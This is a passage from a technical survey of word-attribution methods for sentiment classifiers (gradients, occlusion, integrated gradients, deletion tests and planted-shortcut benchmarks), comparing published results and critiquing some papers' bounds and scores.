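where $\lVert H \rVert$ is the largest curvature in any direction, at some point between the two inputs. Pramanik and colleagues take the gradient at the masked input, but they note that a similar result holds for the gradient at the original input, which is what salience measures use.

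A masked token can be replaced with a mean embedding. If the replacement is the sentence average and only one word changes, $\lVert \Delta \rVert^2$ is the word's deviation score $D$, so the error in the gradient estimate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H \rVert D$. The deviation score can therefore serve as a rough warning that the gradient may be inaccurate, a use that Li and colleagues didn't propose. If training has made sentiment words stand out, the gradient estimate may be least accurate for the words that matter most.

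The bound can be loose. In the redundancy example, where the baseline is zero, the word changes the logit by 2 and the curvature of the probability over that range is at most 0.080. The bound is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.080 \times 4 = 0.160$, while the actual error is 0.066.

Pramanik and colleagues also claim that if every eigenvalue of $H$ (the curvature along each of its principal directions) has a size of at least $\mu$, the error is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. This lower bound holds only if all the eigenvalues have the same sign. With curvatures of 1 and -1 in two dimensions and $\Delta = (1, 1)$, the claimed minimum is 1, but the two contributions cancel and the error is 0. Strong curvature therefore doesn't prove that a gradient estimate is wrong. After their proof, Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that the error may be small in "sign-cancelling directions",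 which contradicts the lemma as stated.

For each token, HETA measures the size of the second derivatives and the change in the model's output distribution when the token is masked, which is a form of occlusion. It multiplies both by a measure of how much attention flows from the token to the prediction. Pramanik and colleagues report better results than nine other methods. One of their main measures is the share of attribution on relevant tokens minus the share on an irrelevant passage. The shares sum to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, but the published averages for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. The upper bound on the error is a more reliable contribution than these scores.

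Curvature also explains why occlusion scores may not add up. Let two words have strengths $a$ and $b$, and let $S(u, v)$ be the output when their strengths are $u$ and $v$. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their separate occlusion scores, then

$$S(a,b) - S(0,0) - R_1 - R_2 = -\int_0^a\!\!\int_0^b \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial u\, \partial v}\, dv\, du$$

The right-hand side depends only on the mixed second derivative, which measures how much one word changes the effect of the other. In the redundancy example, the right-hand side is 0 for the logit and 0.280 for the probability. The 0.280 is the difference between the pair's joint effect, 0.482, and the sum of the separate scores, 0.202. The gradient estimate can be wrong even for a single word, whereas occlusion measures one word's effect exactly and misses only the interactions.

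### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes as a basic requirement that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and produce different predictions, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this requirement because of saturation.

Integrated gradients, the method the paper introduced, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input:

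$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ contains all the embeddings of the sentence, $b$ contains their baselines, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Covert and Lee explain that software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Using fifty points requires fifty forward and backward passes, regardless of how many words the sentence has.

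Occlusion has almost the same form. Ancona and colleagues point out that it equals the input times the average gradient as one feature moves from zero to its actual value. The three signed measures therefore differ only in where they take the gradient.

| Measure | Where it takes the gradient | Score of each redundant word |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times displacement | At the original sentence | 0.035 |
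| Occlusion | Averaged while one word moves from its baseline to its embedding | 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | Averaged while all words move together | 0.241 |

The last column uses the probability scale and a zero baseline. Integrated gradients divides the joint effect of 0.482 equally between the two words. In this symmetric case, the result equals the Shapley value.

Integrated gradients can also detect redundancy that occlusion misses. Suppose each of two negative words has a strength of 1, and the logit is 4 times their combined strength but can't rise above 4. With both words present, the gradient is 0 and removing either word changes nothing. Along the path from zero, the logit rises until both words are at half strength, so each word's integrated gradients score is 2.

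The property behind these results is completeness. The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the output for the sentence and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = S_c(x) - S_c(b)$$

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the whole difference, even under saturation, but not that each word gets the right share. In the four-word example, a method that gave every word 0.5 would also satisfy completeness with a zero baseline, although only "hate" affects the class score.

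Further axioms are necessary to rule out such methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original paper's claims that integrated gradients is unique. One of their sets of axioms combines completeness with linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores. The dummy axiom gives a score of 0 to any feature that never affects the output, which excludes the equal division above. These results show which axioms lead to integrated gradients, but they support the method only for someone who accepts those axioms.

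The scores also depend heavily on the baseline. Pramanik and colleagues describe a function that stays at 0 until the sum of two inputs exceeds 2. The gradient is 0 everywhere between a baseline of (-1, -1) and an input of (0, 0), so both inputs score 0. They call this a failure because a larger change to either input would affect the output. But integrated gradients measures how much each input contributes to the difference in output between those two points, and that difference is 0, so the scores are correct. The second derivatives are also 0 throughout this region, so HETA's curvature term would miss the effect of a larger change too.

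The sentence's average embedding is a poor baseline for integrated gradients when a model's output depends only on the sum of its embeddings, however nonlinear its later layers are. Replacing every word with the average leaves the sum unchanged, so the baseline has the same output as the sentence and the scores add up to 0. The sum also stays constant along the whole path between them, so the gradient never changes. Integrated gradients then gives exactly $g^\top(e_i - \bar e)$, the first-order estimate, and doesn't correct for saturation. A zero baseline doesn't have this problem. The result may not hold for recurrent networks and transformers, which don't reduce a sentence to a sum, but it is a reason to check how much the baseline's output differs from the sentence's.

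### What the unifying frameworks cover

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features in a common framework. Each method requires three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise the feature's influence. Li and colleagues' erasure score deletes words, explains the log-likelihood of the correct label and summarises influence as an average relative change. Occlusion by the average differs in all three, since it inserts a vector, explains the class score and uses a simple difference.

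A companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), adds that every removal-based explanation relies on a set function. For a single review, this function gives the model's output when any given subset of the words is kept. Single-word occlusion compares the full set with each set that lacks one word, whereas the Shapley value uses all possible sets.

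Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, include gradients as well. They treat an explanation as a simple model that imitates the network $f$ near an input $x_0$:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, h, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of simple models (linear for all the methods below), $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of such changes, and $\ell$ measures how badly $h$ imitates $f$. Han and colleagues prove that eight common methods solve this problem with different kinds of change and different measures of error.

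| Method | Changes to the input | What the linear model must match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Random noise that shrinks towards zero | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | Scaling by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Switching one feature at a time | Outputs |

They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. For any explanation that fits a network well under one set of changes, there is another set under which its error is at least as large as the distance between the network and the simple models. It is therefore normal for methods to disagree about a nonlinear network, and asking which explanation is best makes sense only after specifying which changes matter.

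The deviation score fits none of these frameworks, because it doesn't use the network's output. Its only direct link to the other measures is the displacement in the Taylor equation.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing methods that can exactly recover a simple model when the network is itself simple. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient recovers the weights, while occlusion and gradient times input return the weights multiplied by the inputs. They therefore recommend gradients for continuous data and occlusion for binary data. They use sine functions to show that occlusion can fail on continuous data. If the output is $\sin(x)$ and $x = \pi$, setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output at 0, although the gradient is -1. The gradient here detects a dependence that occlusion misses, which is the reverse of saturation.

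A sentence fits both descriptions, because its embeddings are continuous but each word is either present or absent. The recommendation also conflicts with Ancona and colleagues' preference for reporting the effect of a word's presence. The four-word example supports their preference, because the weights (-1, 0) are the same for "hate" and "the", and only multiplying the weights by the embedding shows that "hate" made the difference.

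Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. One choice they list is the reference point, which is often the average over the whole population. The deviation score uses the sentence average instead, so if a paper describes its baseline only as "the mean embedding", readers cannot tell which average it used.

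How the input is changed also affects tests of salience measures. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, and then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method ranks features well, this should barely change the prediction. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients did best when they set the features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. The experiment involved no text, but a test that removes words from reviews is likely to favour occlusion over the gradient norm for the same reason.

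## Word deletion tests on sentiment models

A deletion test checks salience scores against the model's behaviour rather than people's expectations. The tester removes words in order of their scores and records how the prediction changes. If the words the model relies on have the highest scores, removing those words first should change the prediction quickly.

### Four summary numbers

Suppose a model gives "I hate the movie" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and a salience measure ranks "hate" first and "movie" second. Deleting "hate" lowers the probability to 0.40, and deleting both words lowers it to 0.35. The word "hate" alone gets 0.90.

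The switching point is the share of words that have to go before the predicted label changes. One word out of four is enough here, so the switching point is 0.25. Lower values are better. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, combines the falls in probability over the first $K$ deletions:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus 1..k})\big) \Big\rangle$$

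Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_{\setminus 1..k}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-scoring words, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all texts. Higher values are better, and with $K = 2$ the example gives (0.55 + 0.60)/3, or about 0.38.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a fixed set $r$ of high-scoring words:

$$\mathrm{comp} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \mathrm{suff} = f(x) - f(r)$$

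Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the set of words, and sufficiency is the fall when the model sees only that set. Comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small. For "hate" they are 0.55 and 0.05. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) credit ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, with making these two measures standard.

Redundancy affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency differently. If a review calls a film both dull and boring, deleting "dull" may barely change the prediction, while "dull" alone may be enough to produce it. The word then does badly on comprehensiveness and well on sufficiency, although the model and the word's salience score are the same in both tests.

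Testers can also delete the lowest-scoring words first. This should strengthen the prediction if the measure is signed, because those words count against the class. With an unsigned measure, the lowest-scoring words are the ones that hardly affect the prediction.

### Near-equal results on movie reviews

Nguyen ran the test in 2018 on 370 movie reviews, half of them positive. The classifier was a feedforward network with 512 hidden units and an accuracy of 83.2%. The comparison included omission (occlusion by deletion), the signed raw derivative, and LIME with 500 or 5,000 altered texts per explanation. All scores were for the predicted class, and $K$ was 10.

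| Method | AOPC, supporting words | AOPC, opposing words | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0083 | 0.0066 | 0.6843 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.2125 | -0.0727 | 0.1973 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.2425 | -0.0741 | 0.0664 |
| Omission | 0.2440 | -0.0741 | 0.0644 |
| Gradient | 0.2439 | -0.0741 | 0.0639 |

Deleting about 6% of the words in gradient or omission order was enough to change the label, compared with 68% in random order. The gradient and omission switching points did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In the column for opposing words, negative values are better because they mean the probability rose.

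On a second task, distinguishing messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, the gradient had the better switching point (0.2228, against 0.2662 for omission). Omission scores each word by removing it alone from the full text, while the test removes words cumulatively. Omission is therefore guaranteed to do best on the first deletion, but not on later ones.

These summary numbers also depend on the classifier's confidence. For the movie reviews, the rank correlation between confidence and switching point was 0.81 for both omission and the gradient, because a confident classifier needs more deletions before it changes its label. This makes comparisons between models unreliable. Omission's lower AOPC on the network (0.2440) than on Nguyen's logistic regression (0.3724) therefore doesn't show that omission explained the network less well.

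### A wide gap on the treebank

A year later, the gradient norm did much worse. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Leila Arras's group tested the bidirectional LSTM that Li's group had released, using the 1,849 treebank test sentences with at least ten words. They scored the words for the true class once, on the full sentence, and used those scores to choose up to three words to delete from each sentence.

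The tests deleted the highest-scoring words first in correctly classified sentences and measured how far accuracy fell. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy rose. The results are scaled so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion measured on the probability is 100.

| Score | Highest first | Lowest first |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, squared | 35 | -18 |
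| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

The gradient norm falls below random deletion in the last column because it gives its lowest scores to filler words such as "of" and "the". Deleting these rarely corrects a mistake, whereas random deletion sometimes removes a word that caused the mistake.

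The two occlusion measures both set the word's vector to zero and differ only in the output they measure, yet one scores 50 and the other 100 when the lowest-scoring words are deleted first. Suppose removing a word lowers the score for the true class by 0.5 and the score for a rival class by 2. The word supports the true class when measured on the class score, but counts against it when measured on the probability, and deleting the word may correct the prediction. With five classes, the choice of output can matter as much as the choice of salience measure.

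### Why the two studies differ

| | Nguyen | *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Feedforward network | Bidirectional LSTM |
| Input | Probably one number per word, no word order | 60 numbers per word, in order |
| Gradient score | Raw derivative, signed | Squared norm, unsigned |
| Explained class | Predicted | True |
| Texts | Full reviews | Single sentences |

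The sign accounts for much of the contrast. In the LSTM, replacing the squared norm with gradient times input, which keeps the sign, raises the result from 35 to 66. Replacing gradient times input with occlusion on the same class score raises it to 96. This second increase reflects the error of the linear approximation, since gradient times input is the first-order estimate of zero-vector occlusion. The two changes contribute about equally to the gap, although the standard deviations in this column reach almost 16 points.

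When the lowest-scoring words are deleted first, changing the formula adds 49 points, while actually removing words adds only 19. The sign matters most in this order because the test is meant to find opposing words.

Approximation error is probably smaller in Nguyen's network because it does not process words in order. Its words may contribute almost independently, as in the shallow IMDB network of Ancona and colleagues, and the derivative would then accurately estimate the effect of deleting a word. The nearly equal results for gradients and occlusion in 2018 are therefore evidence about signed derivatives in a simple model, and don't extend to gradient norms in networks that combine words in sequence.

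Both studies tested small networks, before large language models were commonly used as classifiers. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the effects of sign and output still matter for newer tests.

### Guessing the model's output

Nguyen also examined whether explanations that do well in the deletion test help people. Crowdworkers saw a review with 10 or 20 highlighted words and had to guess which label the network had given it, even if that label was wrong. On the movie reviews, 445 workers made 8,100 guesses.

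| Highlighted words | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.522 |
| LIME, 500 samples | 0.798 |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 0.851 |
| Gradient | 0.851 |
| Omission | 0.868 |

Even if all guesses were independent, the gap between omission and the gradient would be about 1.4 standard errors, so it isn't evidence that omission is better. On the newsgroup messages, the gradient scored higher than omission (0.790 versus 0.744).

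Reviews that the network misclassified are the most informative, because workers can't guess the network's label correctly just by judging the sentiment themselves. For positive reviews that the network had labelled negative, workers guessed correctly only 35.5% of the time when ten random words were highlighted. Their accuracy was 78.1% with ten words selected by omission and 72.9% with ten selected by the gradient, so these highlights evidently gave them information about the network that they couldn't get from the review alone.

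The crowd also guessed less accurately when the explanation contained errors. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten gradient words with random ones, the crowd's overall accuracy fell from about 86% to 65%, and AOPC fell from 0.263 to 0.041. Across individual explanations, however, the rank correlation between AOPC and crowd accuracy was only 0.15 to 0.37.

Part of the reason is that workers can misunderstand a faithful explanation. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with praise, and omission correctly highlighted these names in a negative review that the network had labelled positive, but most workers guessed "negative". The experiment measures whether people can use an explanation, which requires more than faithfulness.

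### Does the test repeat occlusion?

The deletion test works in almost the same way as occlusion. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* acknowledges this and therefore uses probability-based occlusion as the upper end of its scale, so occlusion scores 100 by definition. The lower scores for gradients are more informative because they show how poorly gradients predict the effect of deletion.

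Like occlusion, the test also runs the model on unnatural text, and removing several words makes this problem worse. Researchers have responded by retraining the model, controlling how much text remains and comparing each explanation with random deletions.

Retraining on the shortened texts makes them familiar to the model. In the retraining test by Pham and colleagues, removing the words with the highest deletion scores lowered accuracy much more than removing random words. Both models had trained on texts with missing words, so the unfamiliarity of shortened texts can't easily explain this gap.

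Retraining a model after deleting words tests whether those words are informative about the label, not whether the original model used them, because the new model may use different words. Suppose a classifier relies on "film" and ignores "dull". A faithful salience score ranks "film" first. After the tester deletes "film" everywhere and retrains, the new model learns to use "dull", so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful score appears to fail. A sentiment dictionary would do well without any access to the original model, because removing all sentiment words leaves little to learn from.

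Recomputing the scores after each round of retraining would reveal redundant words, but it would move the test further from the original model. F-Fidelity is a milder option that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. Basu and Chakraborty object that an audit should examine the model people use, and that fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset. Their first objection applies even more strongly to full retraining.

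### Soft deletion with equal amounts of text

Soft deletion removes words at random instead of deleting a fixed list. Each word's salience score must lie between 0 and 1 because it is used as a probability. In the sufficiency version, it is the probability that the word's embedding stays in the input rather than being replaced by a zero vector. In the comprehensiveness version, it is the probability that the embedding is replaced. The test measures the change in the output distribution using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, then divides it by the distance for an input made up entirely of zero vectors.

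Huang and Chan found a flaw in this procedure. A measure with high average scores keeps more of the text in the sufficiency version and removes more in the comprehensiveness version, so it can do better on both without ranking the words better. Higher values are better in this version of soft sufficiency, and random scores beat plain gradients on IMDB reviews with Llama. Random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while plain gradients kept 21 words and reached 0.087.

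Their correction raises all the scores in a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. With a target of 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 become about 0.79 and 0.21. The order stays the same, and every measure now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

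The correction is sound, but the corrected comprehensiveness test still separates methods poorly on short sentences. On SST-2, random scores ranked second out of nine methods in one of the two main models and first in the other. Plain gradients ranked below random scores in both models on this test, but above them in both on the sufficiency version.

Soft deletion solves the problem of unequal amounts of text, but other problems remain. A test in which random scores rank first has trouble detecting good explanations, at least on single sentences. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs are still unnatural because they contain zero vectors. Every score must also lie between 0 and 1, so a signed measure loses the distinction between words that oppose a prediction and words that don't matter.

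### Random words and a second way of removing them

Basu and Chakraborty keep the top-scoring 20% of tokens, remove the rest and measure how much of the original prediction survives:

$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the prediction score for the full text, $s(r)$ the score when only the kept set remains, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty text. The test repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same size, and the win rate is the share of these that the explanation beats. Any general harm from missing text affects both the explanation's set and the random sets.

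They also remove words either by deleting them or by retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts after filtering out tokens that indicate a label. In their example, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" represent a positive film review. The pair keeps 79% of the prediction signal and has a win rate of 92% with deletion, compared with 39% and 68% with infill.

The method of removal matters in larger samples too. The researchers tested attention weights, averaged over all layers, on 500 texts per dataset. On IMDB, the win rate for Llama 3.1 rose from 52.5% with deletion to 75.3% with infill. Deleting four fifths of a long review damages it badly, while infill preserves its length. On SST-2, switching from deletion to infill lowered the win rate for Qwen 2.5 from 68.4% to 59.6%.

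Results for plain gradients also depend on how words are removed. In a smaller test of GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 texts, their win rate was 52.8% when words were deleted but 22.0% when words were replaced with a token for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the low rate to the degenerate outputs that masking produces in decoders.

Comparing a measure's chosen tokens with random sets is a clear improvement on raw comprehensiveness, which can be high simply because removing any text harms the prediction. However, Basu and Chakraborty call every win rate below 50% "anti-faithful", which is too strict for very short texts because their formula counts ties as losses. If the test keeps one token out of five, a measure that selects tokens at random will tie with a fifth of the random sets and win only 40% of the time. With two tokens out of ten, the chance level is about 49%, so the problem mostly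 disappears in longer sentences.

### Current results for language models

The same study gives the following win rates for plain gradients with deletion.

| Model | Parameters | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 42.6% |
| LFM2 | 2.6 billion | 41.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 42.4% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 46.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 55.4% | 91.4% |
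| Mistral | 7 billion | 47.4% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | 40.5% | 70.2% |

Gradients are near or below chance on short sentences but often do well on full reviews. Llama 3.1 is an exception, with a win rate slightly below 50% on both. In "gorgeous, witty, seductive", its gradient picked out "a" rather than the adjectives. The exact rates should be treated with some caution because they also depend on the prompt. Across five prompts for GPT-2 on SST-2, the gradient's win rate ranged from 46.3% to 64.6%.

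Two other 2026 studies tested an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and Chan deleted tokens in steps of 5% and recorded how often the label changed. They also ran the test in reverse, adding the highest-scoring tokens back first. In this version, fewer label changes are better. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, replaced tokens in IMDB reviews with zero vectors. They took the probability that remained with only the top tokens and subtracted the probability that remained without them.

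| Test | Dataset | Random | Gradient | Gradient times input | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Huang and Chan | SST-2 | 0.287 | 0.274 | 0.306 | Higher |
| Deletion, Huang and Chan | IMDB | 0.177 | 0.168 | 0.193 | Higher |
| Adding back, Huang and Chan | SST-2 | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0.202 | Lower |
| Adding back, Huang and Chan | IMDB | 0.172 | 0.136 | 0.129 | Lower |
| Zero vectors, Jantsch and colleagues | IMDB | 1.49 | 0.06 | 1.69 | Higher |

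On this model, the plain gradient does slightly worse than random when the highest-scoring words are deleted first, but better than random when they are added back first. This could be because the gradient finds only a few of the many sentiment words in a review. Adding those few back would be enough to restore the prediction, but deleting them would leave the others in place.

The results for Mistral fit this explanation. On IMDB, its plain gradient scored about the same as random when Huang and Chan deleted words (0.190 against 0.189) but far better when they added words back (0.106 against 0.185). The high win rate of 78.4% in the previous table also comes from a test that keeps the top words. Anyone who claims that gradients "work" on long reviews should therefore specify whether the test removed or kept the top words.

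Gradient times input does better than the plain gradient in all five rows for Llama, but it barely beats random in the zero-vector test. Jantsch and colleagues' method scored 30.17 in that test. It also takes a dot product with each word's embedding, but replaces the ordinary derivative with a vector passed back through a simplified, partly frozen version of the network. The large improvement suggests that the dot product is a reasonable way to score words and the ordinary derivative is the weak part.

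Value Zeroing, the method most similar to occlusion in these comparisons, sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. With Llama, it had the best deletion results of all the methods on both sentiment datasets, at 0.346 on SST-2 and 0.262 on IMDB. Part of that success comes from the design of the test, as with occlusion in 2019. The method is also slow. Huang and Chan report an average of 45.2 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 0.63 seconds for the plain gradient.

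None of these studies tested the deviation score. Since it has no sign, it would probably share the gradient norm's weakness when the lowest-scoring words are deleted first.

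## Tests with known answers and human annotations

A deletion test can't fairly compare occlusion with the gradient, because occlusion and the test both remove words. A fair test needs a correct answer that is known before anyone computes salience scores. Ordinary sentiment models don't provide one, since nobody knows which words the network uses. Some researchers therefore design tasks or datasets that leave the network only one way to succeed, while others check whether the scores change when the network does. Researchers can also compare the scores with human annotations or a simpler model. Both are independent of the salience measures, but they may not show which words the network uses.

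### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, LSTMs with a single hidden unit learned to add or subtract two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. Each input is a pair of numbers. At two random positions, the first entry of the pair holds a relevant number. Everywhere else, the first entry is zero and the second holds an irrelevant number:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & n_a & 0 & 0 & n_b & 0 \\ n_1 & 0 & n_3 & n_4 & 0 & n_6 \end{pmatrix}$$

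The correct output is $n_a + n_b$ in the addition task and $n_a - n_b$ in the subtraction task. A good salience score should therefore rise with $n_a$, rise with $n_b$ in addition and fall with it in subtraction, and be zero at all other positions. All the numbers have absolute values between 0.5 and 1, and only those in the addition task can be negative. Leila Arras's group trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 inputs and computed scores on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 inputs. The networks solved both tasks almost perfectly, so there is little doubt about which inputs they used.

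| Task | Measure | Correlation with $n_a$ | Correlation with $n_b$ | Share of score on the two relevant positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Gradient times input | 0.9996 | 0.9995 | 99.7% |
| Addition | Occlusion | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction | Gradient times input | 0.979 | -0.988 | 98.3% |
| Subtraction | Occlusion | 0.990 | -0.690 | 25.4% |

Occlusion does poorly on subtraction. Even equal scores at every position would put about 15% of the total on the two relevant ones. The paper's explanation is that every training input had two relevant numbers, so the network probably handles inputs with one missing poorly. Addition is easier in this respect because, unlike subtraction, it doesn't require the network to track which number came first.

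This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the occlusion score falls on irrelevant inputs, and removing one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. The zero vector that replaces the removed input is a more likely cause. Every training input contains a number with an absolute value of at least 0.5, so the network was never trained on a zero vector. A subtracting network might use the irrelevant numbers as a signal to keep its memory unchanged, so a zero vector could disturb that memory.

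If a zero vector erases $n_a$ from memory, replacing $n_b$ with zeros leaves some constant output $c$, and the occlusion score for $n_b$ is $n_a - n_b - c$. Because the two numbers are independent and have the same variance, the score's correlation with $n_b$ is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about -0.71. The measured average of -0.69 is close to this, though the 50 networks differed widely. If this explanation is right, the result is evidence against the zero baseline more than against occlusion itself. An ordinary irrelevant input such as (0, 0.75) would be a more natural baseline for this task.

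Gradient times input works here partly because the target is linear. The derivative must also not vanish as it passes back through the sequence. As Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues explain in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), an LSTM can pass errors back to early inputs without shrinking them if its forget gate, which controls how much old content stays in memory, is close to 1. Standard recurrent networks assign more credit to recent inputs, so gradient times input might do worse on them.

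The paper leaves out the gradient norm because it performed poorly. It is bound to perform poorly on the addition task, because a network that adds up the first entries is linear and has the same gradient norm at every position.

The deviation score, by contrast, could find the right positions in the subtraction task without any network. If all the non-zero numbers in a sequence of 13 were 0.75, the two relevant inputs would each score 0.81 and the others 0.03, because only two of the vectors have a non-zero first entry. A fair test of the deviation score would need irrelevant inputs that are as unusual as the relevant ones.

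The paper calls its arithmetic tasks a necessary but not sufficient test. They contain no redundancy and their targets are linear, so success on them doesn't show that gradient times input can explain a saturated sentiment classifier. Failure is more informative because word order matters in sentiment too.

### Shortcuts planted in film reviews

Sentiment classifiers often learn shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted their own shortcuts so that they would know which tokens a faithful measure should rank highest.

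They added new tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", to the vocabulary and used them in three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if another special token is present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To create an example, they took a random text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two shortcuts that involve a pair of tokens, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was informative by itself.

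Bastings and colleagues then checked that the networks had learned the shortcuts. Networks trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Networks trained on the original data were right only half the time on the same texts, so the planted tokens must account for the difference.

The table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that a measure ranks at the top. For a pair of tokens, only the top two places count. The LSTM is bidirectional. LIME stands in for occlusion, which the study didn't include, and uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

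| Network | Measure | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, pair | IMDB, single | IMDB, context | IMDB, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
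| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient norm is the best of these measures for BERT, but for the LSTM its precision is only about 0.50, which is what a measure would get if it always found one of the two tokens in a pair and missed the other. Gradient times input usually does better than the norm on the LSTM but fails on BERT. Researchers who tested only one architecture could therefore have recommended either measure, depending on which architecture they chose.

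### How small choices change the result

Choosing the L1 or L2 norm made little difference in most cases. Averaging the signed derivatives worked much worse because positive and negative values cancel out. With BERT, it reduced precision on single tokens in SST-2 from 0.99 to about 0.4.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient norm works well for BERT because the model's residual connections, which let information skip layers, make gradients less noisy. This doesn't explain why gradient times input fails. It may fail because BERT normalises the vector at each position right after the embedding layer, so scaling the vector has little effect on later layers. Gradient times input measures the response to such scaling, so it may be close to zero even for a decisive token.

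The results for integrated gradients fit this explanation. With a zero baseline, it had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whether it used 100 or 1,000 steps. If scaling the vectors leaves the output unchanged, the gradient points in the same direction all along the path from zero, so averaging it can't change the ranking.

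The precision of integrated gradients changed with the baseline. For single tokens in IMDB reviews, using BERT's logit, it was 0.59 with zero vectors as the baseline, 0.99 with mask tokens and 0.28 with padding tokens.

Switching from logits to probabilities affected integrated gradients but made little difference to the other gradient measures. The networks in this study have a single logit, so the switch multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, $p(1-p)$, and leaves the ranking by gradient norm or gradient times input unchanged. Integrated gradients adds up gradients from many points, and the factor differs from point to point, so its ranking can change. With mask tokens as the baseline, switching to probabilities lowered its precision on single tokens in IMDB from 0.99 to 0.80.

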